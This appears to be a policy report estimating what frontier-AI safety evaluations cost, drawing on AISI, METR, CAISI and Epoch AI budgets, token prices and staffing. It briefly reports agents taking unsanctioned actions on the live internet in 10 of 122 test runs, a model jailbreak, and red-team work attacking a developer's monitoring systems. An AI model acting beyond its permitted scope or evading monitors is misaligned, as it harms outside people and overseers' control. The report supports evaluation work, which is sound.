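Who should pay for this is still undecided. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the files that make up the model. An agency that held those files would have to protect them from theft and rent or buy GPUs to run the model.

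### Short windows and shared endpoints

Some testers told Axios that their time with a model before release had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The connection has a usage limit, which they reach too quickly to run large evaluations before the release.

Suppose the developer allows one million tokens a minute and four evaluators share them equally. Each gets 250,000 a minute, or 360 million a day. The 4.25 billion tokens for five attempts at each of METR's tasks would then take almost 12 days of continuous running. That just about fits into ten business days if the runs continue overnight and through the weekend in between. In a three-day window, the evaluator could complete one attempt at each task and little more. (The limit might also treat cached tokens more generously, which would help.)

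A short access window saves the evaluator very little money, because it still has to hire staff and build tests. A short window may even raise costs if the evaluator keeps extra people on its payroll to work on a model during the few days it is available. Some of those people will have less urgent work between releases.

Access can also end before the evaluator has finished checking. After AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration before the model's release. At the rates above, another six hours of one expert's time would have cost $600 to $1,500, which AISI's budget could easily have covered. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

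Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because developers take part voluntarily and evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants third parties to test models during training because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before its release. Earlier testing would also give evaluators more time, but the versions they tested would still change.

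### Containment

Evaluators have to keep the agents they test from harming anyone outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, both common practice at the time, to find out the most the models could do. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

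The security team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. AISI also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. Reading every run in full, at five hours each, would have taken 610 hours and cost about $61,000 to $152,000 in staff time.

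The lasting costs are probably larger. AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable, and introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR is to review the incident independently.

AISI has not put a price on these measures. Software can do much of the live monitoring, and if it reads each run once, it should add well under a dollar to a run that costs $10. Having a person ready to respond at any hour is much more expensive:

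- Hours to cover: 24 × 365 = 8,760 a year
- Hours per person: 45 weeks × 40 = 1,800 a year
- Staff needed: 8,760 ÷ 1,800 = about 5
- Cost: 5 × 45 weeks × $4,000 to $10,000 = $0.9 million to $2.25 million a year

For an agency that assesses ten models a year, that is $90,000 to $225,000 per model, about as much as a small assessment team costs. An agency could pay less by putting staff on call at home or by using the security team of a larger government body. It could also run dangerous tests only during working hours, but the 12 days of continuous running in the rate-limit example would then take about seven working weeks, far longer than METR had with Opus 5.5.

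## What evaluation organisations spend for each model they assess

Dividing an organisation's yearly spending by the number of models it assesses gives a fully loaded cost of about £4.4 million per model for AISI and about $2.7 million per report for METR in 2024. Adding up the costs of the separate parts of an assessment, as estimated in the previous sections, gives less than $1 million in both cases. Most of the difference is probably spending on other work, but the earlier estimates may also have missed some of the testing.

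### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which in April 2025 allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) said that AISI had tested over 30 models in the approximately two years since November 2023.

- Models per year: 30 ÷ 2 = 15
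- Cost per model: £66 million ÷ 15 = £4.4 million, or about $5.9 million at an assumed $1.35 to the pound

This is almost certainly too high as an estimate of what testing costs, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) also spends money on other work. Its *About* page lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, along with in-house research on subjects such as how to control a misaligned model and how society can adapt to AI. AISI also writes free testing software and briefs policymakers. If all £15 million of grants came out of a single year's budget, the remaining £51 million would come to £3.4 million per model.

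However, £4.4 million is not a strict upper limit, because the count of models is vague. In July 2026, nine months after the minister's answer, DSIT (2026) was still giving the total as "more than 30". Perhaps nobody had updated the number. But if AISI really had tested only about 30 models by the end of March 2026, it took 29 months to do so:

- Models per year: 30 ÷ 29 × 12 = 12.4
- Cost per model: £66 million ÷ 12.4 = £5.3 million

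MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* gives a firmer count of models for one year. Dividing the 2025/26 budget of £66 million by 16 gives £4.1 million per model, but that budget is for a later year. Only about half of 2025/26 falls within the two years that the minister described, and AISI may have spent less before then. The £66 million is also a planned budget, and DSIT (2025) warns in its later plans, which give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27, that such figures will not necessarily match actual spending.

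The £66 million excludes some of AISI's computing costs. AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, but DSIT budgeted for those under UK Research and Innovation in its April 2025 allocations. The omission probably matters more for research and tests of open models than for tests of closed models, which usually run on the developer's own machines.

Staff time offers a rough check on the ratio. AISI has over 100 technical staff, who together work at least 4,500 person-weeks a year if each works 45 weeks. At the previous section's estimate of 20 to 40 person-weeks per pre-release assessment, 15 assessments would take 300 to 600 person-weeks, or only 7% to 13% of the technical staff's time.

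Either AISI's staff spend most of their time on other work, or the estimate of 20 to 40 person-weeks per assessment is too low for AISI, and both are plausible. The estimate relied on team sizes and durations from METR. AISI may test the same model in more fields, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the institute tests models both before and after release. If technical staff spent half their time on assessments, each assessment would take 150 person-weeks and cost $0.6 million to $1.5 million.

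### METR

METR's tax filing is the best public record of what a nonprofit evaluator spends. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR's expenses as $8,234,524 for the year ending in December 2024. METR lists three model reports from that year, on GPT-4o, o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing its total expenses by three gives about $2.7 million per report.

Dividing METR's 2024 expenses by the nine reports it published in 2025 gives a much lower figure, $0.9 million per report, which is accurate only if METR spent no more in 2025 than in 2024. It probably spent more, since it finished 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* had also announced about $17 million in new funding in October 2024, although some of it may already be in the 2024 accounts.

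- If spending in 2025 stayed the same: $8.2 million ÷ 9 = $0.9 million per report
- If it doubled: $16.5 million ÷ 9 = $1.8 million
- If it tripled: $24.7 million ÷ 9 = $2.7 million

METR's cost per report fell in 2025 unless its spending tripled that year. Any such drop is weak evidence of what the work on each model costs. For example, METR didn't have to negotiate access terms for its three reports on Chinese models.

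The 2024 figure has problems too. METR published a report on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on 31 January 2025, and must have done some of that work in 2024. Counting it as a 2024 report lowers the cost to $2.1 million each. METR had also only just become an independent nonprofit. Its net assets at the end of 2024 equal its surplus for that year, so it apparently started the year with none. Some of the $8.2 million may therefore have been spent on setting up the organisation, which a new agency would also have to pay for.

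Salaries, including those of executives, made up $4.1 million of the expenses, or about half. The filing also allows a check on the pay rates in the previous section, which assumed salaries of $120,000 and $300,000. Eleven people in ProPublica's list received pay, and their median was about $236,000 including pay from related organisations:

- Cost per person-week: $236,000 × 1.5 ÷ 45 = about $7,900

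This figure is close to the $8,000 implied by the cost of the laboratory trial, but it may be out of date. METR's founder Beth Barnes describes the pay that AI companies offer as "skyrocketing" in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

If METR's average salary was $200,000, the $4.1 million paid for about 20 people, who would have worked 900 person-weeks. Three assessments of 20 to 40 person-weeks would have taken 7% to 13% of that time, the same share as at AISI. (The match is a coincidence, and the real share at METR may be lower, because the average salary was probably below $200,000.)

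METR may not know the value of the donated tokens that its accounts leave out. In its post about the stolen key, METR (2026) explains that it had no natural ceiling on token spending because it wasn't paying, and that it couldn't set a limit on keys like the one the attackers took. Its normal use was also so heavy that the attackers' use did not stand out. Still, at the previous section's upper limit of $109,000 per evaluation, three evaluations would add only 4% to METR's 2024 expenses. The tokens it uses for research could add more.

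The ratio is even less useful for 2026. METR had published two model reports by the end of September, and it has clearly grown since 2024. Its staff page lists 25 technical staff, who would cost about $8.9 million a year at the 2024 pay rate, more than the whole organisation spent in 2024. Dividing that staff cost alone by two gives almost $4.5 million per report.

But those staff also did much other work. METR's *动态*, a Chinese version of its list of posts, includes two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the first half of the year. According to the same list, one researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. At $7,900 a week, this cost about $24,000 in staff time, not counting any preparation or help from colleagues. METR also completed the four-company pilot, the Hugging Face investigation and the assessment of Anthropic's research.

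In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, almost nine times its 2024 expenses. This total is also a poor measure of what an evaluation costs, because the money is for research and investigations as well as risk assessments, and donors often pay out a commitment over several years.

### Epoch AI's computing grant

Epoch AI is unusual in having a published grant for computing alone. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in July 2026, marked "Compute budget". The page does not say how long the money should last or how many models it should cover, so it does not give a cost per model. It does allow some comparisons with earlier prices:

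- AutoformBench, at its average of $14,000 per model: $600,000 ÷ $14,000 = about 43 models
- FrontierMath Erdős, at the roughly $37,000 that Astra's first run really cost: $600,000 ÷ $37,000 = about 16 models
- All Epoch AI's attempts at FrontierMath Erdős: $220,000 ÷ $600,000 = 37% of the grant

A single difficult benchmark could therefore use up more than a third of the grant, if the grant paid for it. Computing still seems to be a small part of Epoch AI's spending, since the same funder gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, about 38 times as much. But the two grants may cover different periods, and Epoch AI also does a lot of research that involves no testing, such as tracking data centres.

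The same page lists "model evaluations" that Epoch AI carried out for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch AI says it may leave engagements under $30,000 off the list, so the companies probably paid at least that much for each job. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. The page does not describe the tests.

### The United States and the European Union

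The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published a budget and a count of evaluations, but they cover different periods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says that Congress allocated CAISI $10 million, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000" to "expand" NIST's work. CAISI could therefore have spent less than the full $10 million, or had other NIST money to spend as well.

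Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites NIST as saying that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a running total, whereas the $10 million covers one year. Dividing the $10 million by 40 therefore mismatches periods, as does dividing METR's 2024 expenses by its 2025 reports. The result, $250,000 per evaluation, is not comparable with AISI's £4.4 million. If CAISI completed ten of the 40 in the year the money covers, the figure would be $1 million.

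The European AI Office's spending per model can't be calculated, because no figure is available for its own evaluation spending or for the number of models it has tested. It pays METR for technical assistance and Epoch AI for consultations, so some of its spending on evaluation appears in their accounts as income.

Payments like these also mean that adding the organisations' budgets together could count the same money two or even three times. AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR hired Epoch AI in 2025 to build a software benchmark.

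### Reconciling the two methods

The table applies the cost identity to METR and AISI, using the number of models each assessed. Both columns use the earlier estimate of 20 to 40 person-weeks, priced at $7,900 a week for METR and $4,000 to $10,000 a week for AISI. AISI's token cost assumes five test suites that each cost as much to run as the cyber suite priced earlier.

The test construction cost in METR's column is $470,000 a year, which assumes one suite like the 40 long tasks in the section on building tests. The low end of AISI's range also assumes one such suite. The high end adds two biology benchmarks as expensive as VCT and LAB-Bench, for a total of $3.3 million a year if all three lasted 14 months. AISI's column also includes the cost of having security staff ready at any hour. None of these figures come from the organisations' own accounts.

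| Part of the cost | METR, 2024, per report | AISI, 2025/26, per model |
|---|---|---|
| Models or reports in a year | 3 | 15 |
| Tokens | $0, because companies donate them | $20,000 to $100,000 |
| Staff time on the assessment | $158,000 to $316,000 | $80,000 to $400,000 |
| Test construction | $157,000 | $31,000 to $220,000 |
| Security staff at any hour | Not included | $60,000 to $150,000 |
| **Sum of the parts** | **$315,000 to $473,000** | **$191,000 to $870,000** |
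| **Total spending ÷ output** | **$2.7 million** | **$5.9 million** |
| Difference | $2.3 million to $2.4 million | $5.1 million to $5.7 million |

The component costs account for only 11% to 17% of METR's spending per report and 3% to 15% of AISI's. A benchmark pass that costs a few thousand dollars accounts for even less. Even if AISI's token costs were ten times the highest figure in the table, they would come to $1 million per model, leaving most of the $5.9 million unexplained.

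Research is probably the largest item in the difference. It is hard to separate from testing, because an evaluator often has to invent a method before using it. METR based its four-company pilot partly on four of its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to mimic sunlight. Someone had to devise and build those challenges and interpret the results. Little of that work appears in METR's accounts as a cost of assessing a particular model, but the pilot would have been weaker without it.

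Payments to outsiders for building tests account for much less. The human baselines for METR's first time-horizon suite cost perhaps $354,000, and METR paid task writers a little over $100,000. Even if METR had paid all of this in 2024, it would have been less than 6% of that year's expenses. Most of the cost of building tests is probably in METR's staff salaries, where it can't be distinguished from the cost of other work.

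Evaluators also pay for capacity that they need only some of the time. Six of METR's nine reports from 2025 came out in the 75 days between 31 January and 16 April. After the November report, METR did not publish another for seven months. Suppose an agency had to produce the same reports on the same dates, and each took 20 to 40 person-weeks:

- Work spread evenly over the year: 9 × 20 to 40 = 180 to 360 person-weeks, or 4 to 8 people
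- Busiest 11 weeks: 6 × 20 to 40 = 120 to 240 person-weeks, or 11 to 22 people

An agency with enough staff for the busy period would have almost three times as many as it needed on average. Publication dates are only a rough guide to when people did the work, and METR could test the Chinese models whenever it had time. But a regulator with a legal duty to test models before release would be less able to postpone work. Its staff could build tests in quiet periods, if the people who run assessments can also do that.

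Some of the difference comes from assessment work that the counts leave out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it does not include results from every method AISI uses, and CAISI has evaluated some models that the public has never seen. If AISI tests one model before release, again after the developer changes its safeguards, and a third time after release, the count rises by only one. METR's list of model reports leaves out two reviews it published in October 2025, one of OpenAI's tests on its gpt-oss models and one of an Anthropic risk report. Counting them would raise METR's 2025 total from nine to 11.

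The sum of the parts is too low a budget, because an agency that paid for nothing else would soon have outdated tests and nobody able to design new ones. The full ratio is too high for an agency that doesn't plan to give out grants or run a large research programme. If half of each organisation's spending supported its assessments, METR's 2024 cost would be about $1.4 million per report and AISI's about $3.0 million per model. The one-half share is a guess, but these figures are more realistic for planning than either end of the table's range.

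The marginal cost is far lower. On the table's assumptions, assessing a sixteenth model in a year would add about $100,000 to $500,000 to AISI's spending on tokens and staff time, as long as it had staff to spare.

### Records that would narrow the range

The most useful record would be a timesheet from a single pre-release assessment, listing who worked on it and for how long, including preparation and writing. It would show whether an assessment takes about 20 to 40 person-weeks, or whether AISI's take closer to 150. An evaluator could publish this without revealing anything about the model.

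METR's 2025 tax filing would replace the guesses about its spending that year. Its full 2024 filing might separate evaluations from research, because US nonprofits have to describe their largest programmes and give the expenses of each. For AISI, a planner would need actual spending by activity and a dated list of the models tested, with the number of rounds of testing for each. CAISI's count of 40 evaluations would be much more informative with the dates of the evaluations and CAISI's spending in each year.

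Developers could fill in the missing computing costs. They already record how many tokens each customer uses, so OpenAI or Anthropic could work out what METR's evaluations would have cost at list price. METR would have to separate the tokens it used for evaluations from those used for research, perhaps by using a different API key for each.

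## How the cost of an evaluation changes from year to year

The estimates so far use prices from 2025 and 2026, but an agency has to budget several years ahead. Running the best available model gets more expensive each year, even though reaching a given benchmark score gets much cheaper. An agency that tests frontier models benefits little from the cheaper scores, because it has to run the best models.

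### Cheaper scores, dearer models

In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends. They collected token prices from archived pages of the ranking company Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified.

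To find the cost of a fixed level of performance, they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

**log(cost of one pass) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time**

The logit of a score is log(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The number c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. The main analysis excluded any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

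The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on the mathematics test and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7, which would mean the cost rose, to 32.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is the more important number for an evaluator, but it is less reliable because it comes from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The trend across all models was milder. Gundlach and colleagues write that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, but their chart caption says it rose. They also left out the newer agent benchmarks, which a safety evaluator is most likely to need.

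Later estimates of the fall vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman and Luke Emberson looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, and found that the cost had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest for new capabilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the decline starts at 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) and slows to 32% (about fivefold a year) after two years. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, gave a fall of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it counted only the price per token, not the number of tokens a model needs.

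Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. His index covers the whole market and adjusts for capability. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. This index too measures the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but he could not tell from the data whether it was rising or falling.

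Zhu found that companies rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. The list price of the same model fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that could do more for a similar price. An evaluator therefore can't save much by waiting six months to test a frontier model, because the better value by then will come from a different model.

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Source |
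|---|---|---|---|
| Token price at a fixed score | Three years | Falls 9- to 900-fold | Epoch AI |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold | Roodman |
| Cost of a benchmark pass at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Token price at a fixed capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls about 40% | Zhu |
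| Average list price of the benchmarked models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | Rises about 7% | Zhu |
| Cost of a benchmark pass with the best-scoring model | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

### Why cheaper tokens don't lower the bill

The median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). But that median includes many small, cheap models. An agency that has to test a new flagship model pays that model's price, and usually gives it longer and harder tasks than the previous flagship got.

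A benchmark of long computer tasks shows how quickly this adds up. For *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues kept the 46 tasks of the first version, which had come out about three months earlier, and added 31 more. They also raised the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. Later steps cost more as the agent's record grows, so the first hour accounted for only 18% of the spending on all 15 models, the second for 31% and the third for 51%. If about 14 of the second hour's 31 points fell in its first half, the change from the first version to the second looks like this:

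- Longer limit: 100% ÷ (18% + 14%) = about 3.1 times the cost
- More tasks: 77 ÷ 46 = about 1.7 times
- Together: about 5 times

So the same model would cost about five times as much to test on the new version, at the same token prices. Li and colleagues did not apply a discount for cached text, which would make the increase smaller. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, reports a similar result for a different limit, the number of messages an agent can send. When agents could send more messages, their token use often grew faster than the limit did.

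With the longer limit, 42% of successes across all the models came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have ranked Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth. But GPT-6 Astra found 34 of its 36 solutions within the first hour. An evaluator testing only Astra could have saved most of the money by stopping there, but could not have known that beforehand.

Newer models can also cost more per token. Li and colleagues estimate that a full pass cost $30,581 with Astra, about six times as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra used only 18% more tokens. They probably overestimate the gap, because their figure for Sol works out to $2.02 per million tokens, about half the input price that *LongCapHarness* gives for it, and Epoch AI found that Astra's prices were only about twice Sol's.

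Both bills would also be much lower with cached text. Sol has the same list prices as Opus 5.5, for which the hypothetical run in the first section averaged $0.55 per million tokens. If Sol gets the same discount and Astra costs twice as much:

- Sol: 77 tasks × 33.5 million tokens × $0.55 per million = about $1,400
- Astra: 77 tasks × 39.4 million tokens × $1.10 per million = about $3,300

On these assumptions, testing the newer model costs about 2.4 times as much, mostly because of its token prices.

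Falling prices do help an evaluator that wants to know whether cheap models now match earlier frontier models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months. An agency could use such savings to check small open models for a dangerous ability it had already found in a large one. These checks would be worthwhile because the same fall in price makes the ability affordable to more people.

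### The dispute over long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks agents may be getting more expensive even after allowing for the longer tasks they can do. His December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours the task takes a person. If a model's horizon is two hours and a two-hour task costs $20 to run, its hourly cost is $10.

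Ord used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent per task. He could not use METR's total spending on each model because METR wants to find the best a model can do, so it keeps adding tokens until the results stop improving, and sometimes goes far past that point. Every model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond this, extra spending lengthens the horizon less and less. Ord puts a model's saturation point where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

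At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. A human engineer cost $120. Costs were much higher near the limits of the models' abilities:

- Grok 4, where its results begin to level off: $13 an hour
- GPT-5, on 45-minute tasks: $13 × 0.75 hours = about $10 per task
- GPT-5, on two-hour tasks: $120 × 2 hours = $240 per task
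- o3, on 1.5-hour tasks: $350 × 1.5 hours = $525 per task

GPT-5 cost about 24 times as much on tasks less than three times as long. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

Redwood Research replied that longer tasks need more tokens, just as they need more of a person's time. If a new model does tasks that are twice as long at twice the cost, it costs the same fraction of a human wage as before, so companies can repeat that kind of progress without their models becoming too expensive compared with human workers. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence that costs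 behaved this way.

Redwood Research and Ord disagree about whether costs are growing faster than time horizons. Comparing the doubling times of costs and time horizons could settle this. AISI's power law, in which the tokens needed grow no faster than human time, is consistent with Redwood's view. But it is based on the cheapest success by any agent on each task, while Ord considers an evaluator pushing one model to its limit.

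An evaluator's bills rise in both cases. Suppose the time horizon grows fourfold a year, and that an agent costs $12 an hour at first, a tenth of Ord's figure for an engineer. The agency runs 40 tasks at the limit of the model's ability, five times each:

| Year | Task length | 200 runs, hourly cost constant | 200 runs, hourly cost doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | $24,000 | $24,000 |
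| 2 | 40 hours | $96,000 | $192,000 |
| 3 | 160 hours | $384,000 | $1.5 million |

If Redwood Research is right, an evaluation costs 16 times as much in the third year as in the first, or 64 times as much if hourly costs also double each year. Even on Redwood Research's account, each model becomes expensive on tasks near the end of its range, where safety evaluators do much of their testing. Whichever side is right about the long-run trend, an evaluator should therefore use something like Ord's higher hourly costs for its hardest tasks.

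Epoch AI argues that high costs don't last. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Businesses can wait for the price to fall, but an agency that tests models before release has to pay the initial price every time.

METR's published time horizons would not necessarily reveal higher costs either. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says he would not be surprised if the horizons kept rising partly because of increased spending, since the measure does not account for cost.

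### What automation can save

Nobody seems to have published staff hours for an evaluation before and after introducing automation, so the saving is hard to estimate. Shared software clearly helps. With free tools from METR or AISI, a new agency can avoid the person-week that it could take Kapoor and colleagues to set up a benchmark. For ten benchmarks, that might be a one-time saving of $40,000 to $100,000.

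Using an AI to read transcripts saves staff time on every evaluation, but longer runs cancel some of the saving. In the earlier example, a person needed nearly three weeks to read the runs that an AI reader had flagged. If the transcripts became three times as long, the same job would take almost nine weeks. To keep it to three weeks, staff would need the AI to flag only about 3% of the runs, and they would have to trust that it had not missed anything important. Automation also saves little time on other work, such as negotiating with a developer over what the evaluator may publish.

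AI can also help build tests. Li and colleagues produced 30 of their new tasks with a standard procedure. They ran a working piece of scientific or engineering software on many inputs, showed the agent some of the results, and asked it to write a program that behaves the same way. They kept other results hidden for grading. They also had a DeepSeek model check that each task's instructions matched its grader.

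These tasks may soon become too easy to be useful. Astra solved 24 of the 30. In the whole benchmark, 24 tasks were not solved by any model, and 20 of those came from the older part, which people had designed one at a time. An agency that relied on the cheaper method might have to replace its tests more often.

Other tools reduce the computing bill. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that monitors an agent's run, predicts whether the agent will succeed, and ends the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. The system preserved the agents' ranking and each agent's overall success rate. It could still end a run before a rare, late success on a dangerous task, so a safety evaluator should try it on easier tasks first.

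### Three years of costs

The projection below is for an agency that assesses ten models a year. It starts from the earlier estimates, all per model:

- Computing: five test suites × $10,000 = $50,000
- Staff: 30 person-weeks × $7,900 = $237,000
- Test construction: $470,000 a year ÷ 10 models = $47,000

Computing costs triple each year, which is the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-scoring models. The growth rates for staff and test construction are guesses. Staff costs grow by 10% a year, assuming that pay rises and that automation only just keeps up with the extra work. Test construction costs grow by 25% a year because harder tests take longer to write.

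| Cost per model | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $50,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Staff | $237,000 | $261,000 | $287,000 | $315,000 |
| Test construction | $47,000 | $59,000 | $73,000 | $92,000 |
| **Total** | **$334,000** | **$470,000** | **$810,000** | **$1,757,000** |
| Computing's share | 15% | 32% | 56% | 77% |

Computing overtakes staff costs after about a year and a half. The date depends heavily on the starting bill and the growth rate. With staff costs still growing by 10%, the wait would be:

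| Computing per model now | Doubles each year | Triples each year | Grows 18-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| $50,000 | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 7 months |
| $100,000 | 1.4 years | 10 months | 4 months |

If computing costs stay flat, as the average for SWE-bench Verified roughly did, they never overtake staff costs. If they start at $50,000, they have to grow by about 85% a year to overtake staff costs within three years. A real agency's computing costs are very unlikely to grow as fast as in the 18-fold column for long, because $50,000 would become $292 million in three years.

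The comparison also counts only staff who work on assessments. METR's whole payroll in 2024, which also included researchers and managers, came to about $1.4 million per report. If computing costs started at $50,000 and tripled each year, they would take about three years to reach that amount, or longer if payroll per report also grew.

If an agency kept its computing budget at $50,000 per model while the cost of a full test tripled each year, after three years it could pay for only one twenty-seventh of the test, or about three of 80 tasks. It could instead run more tasks with a lower computing limit on each, but then it would probably underestimate the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending, but much less of the progress on the other two benchmarks.

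Test construction could become a bigger problem than computing. The 25% growth rate assumes that the agency mostly estimates how long its longest tasks take people, as METR does. If the agency measures these times instead, the cost rises with the length of the tasks. If tasks became four times as long each year, as in the earlier example, the cost of building tests would rise from $47,000 per model to $188,000 after one year and $752,000 after two. It would overtake staff costs after about 15 months, a few months before computing did.

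## How many models a year a given budget covers

An agency with $10 million a year could complete about 17 pre-release assessments if each one takes 30 person-weeks, or three if each takes 150. Developers released at least 40 major models in the year to June 2026, so an agency of that size would have to choose which ones to examine in depth. A $200 million agency could probably assess them all if it could hire enough people.

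### The formula and a common mistake

An agency has to pay its fixed costs first, and the rest of the budget goes on assessments:

**models per year = (budget − fixed costs) ÷ marginal cost per model**

With a budget of $10 million, fixed costs of $5 million and a marginal cost of $287,000 (the central estimate below), the result is:

- ($10 million − $5 million) ÷ $287,000 = 17.4 models

The fully loaded cost of this agency's work is $10 million ÷ 17.4, or about $574,000 per model. A planner who knows only that figure can divide the whole budget by it and get 17.4 again. The mistake is to subtract the fixed costs and then divide by the fully loaded figure:

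- Wrong: ($10 million − $5 million) ÷ $574,000 = 8.7 models

This counts the fixed costs twice, which in this case halves the answer. The mistake is easy to make because any per-model figure calculated from AISI's and METR's total spending already includes a share of the fixed costs.

A fully loaded figure is also a poor guide for an agency of a different size. If the budget doubled to $20 million and the fixed costs stayed at $5 million, the agency could assess 52 models, but dividing $20 million by the fully loaded figure of $574,000 gives 35.

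### Three budgets at three depths

The table below gives the marginal cost of each depth of evaluation, made up of computing costs plus staff time. A person-week costs $4,000 in the low case, $7,900 in the central case and $10,000 in the high case.

| Depth | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass | $4,400 + 0.5 weeks = $6,400 | $14,000 + 1 week = $22,000 | $37,000 + 2 weeks = $57,000 |
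| Pre-release assessment | $20,000 + 20 weeks = $100,000 | $50,000 + 30 weeks = $287,000 | $100,000 + 150 weeks = $1.6 million |
| Company-level assessment | $20,000 + 33 weeks = $152,000 | $50,000 + 50 weeks = $445,000 | $100,000 + 270 weeks = $2.8 million |

The computing bills for benchmark passes are the average for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the average for AutoformBench, and the actual cost of Astra's first run at FrontierMath Erdős. The staff time for benchmark passes is a guess. The 150 weeks for a pre-release assessment is the time each AISI assessment would take if AISI's technical staff spent half their time on them. The high case for a company-level assessment assumes a team of six embedded in one company for a year. Company-level assessments have the same computing bills as pre-release ones because METR ran its own tests in the four-company pilot.

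An agency that only runs public benchmarks needs no secure facilities or tests of its own, so its fixed costs are set at $2 million, enough for five engineers and some equipment. For the two deeper kinds of work, fixed costs take half the budget, the same guess as in the comparison with METR's and AISI's spending. A $10 million agency could spend its half like this:

- Four test suites, one for each of four risk areas: 4 × $470,000 = $1.9 million
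- Security staff at any hour: 5 people × 45 weeks × $7,900 = $1.8 million
- Everything else: $1.3 million

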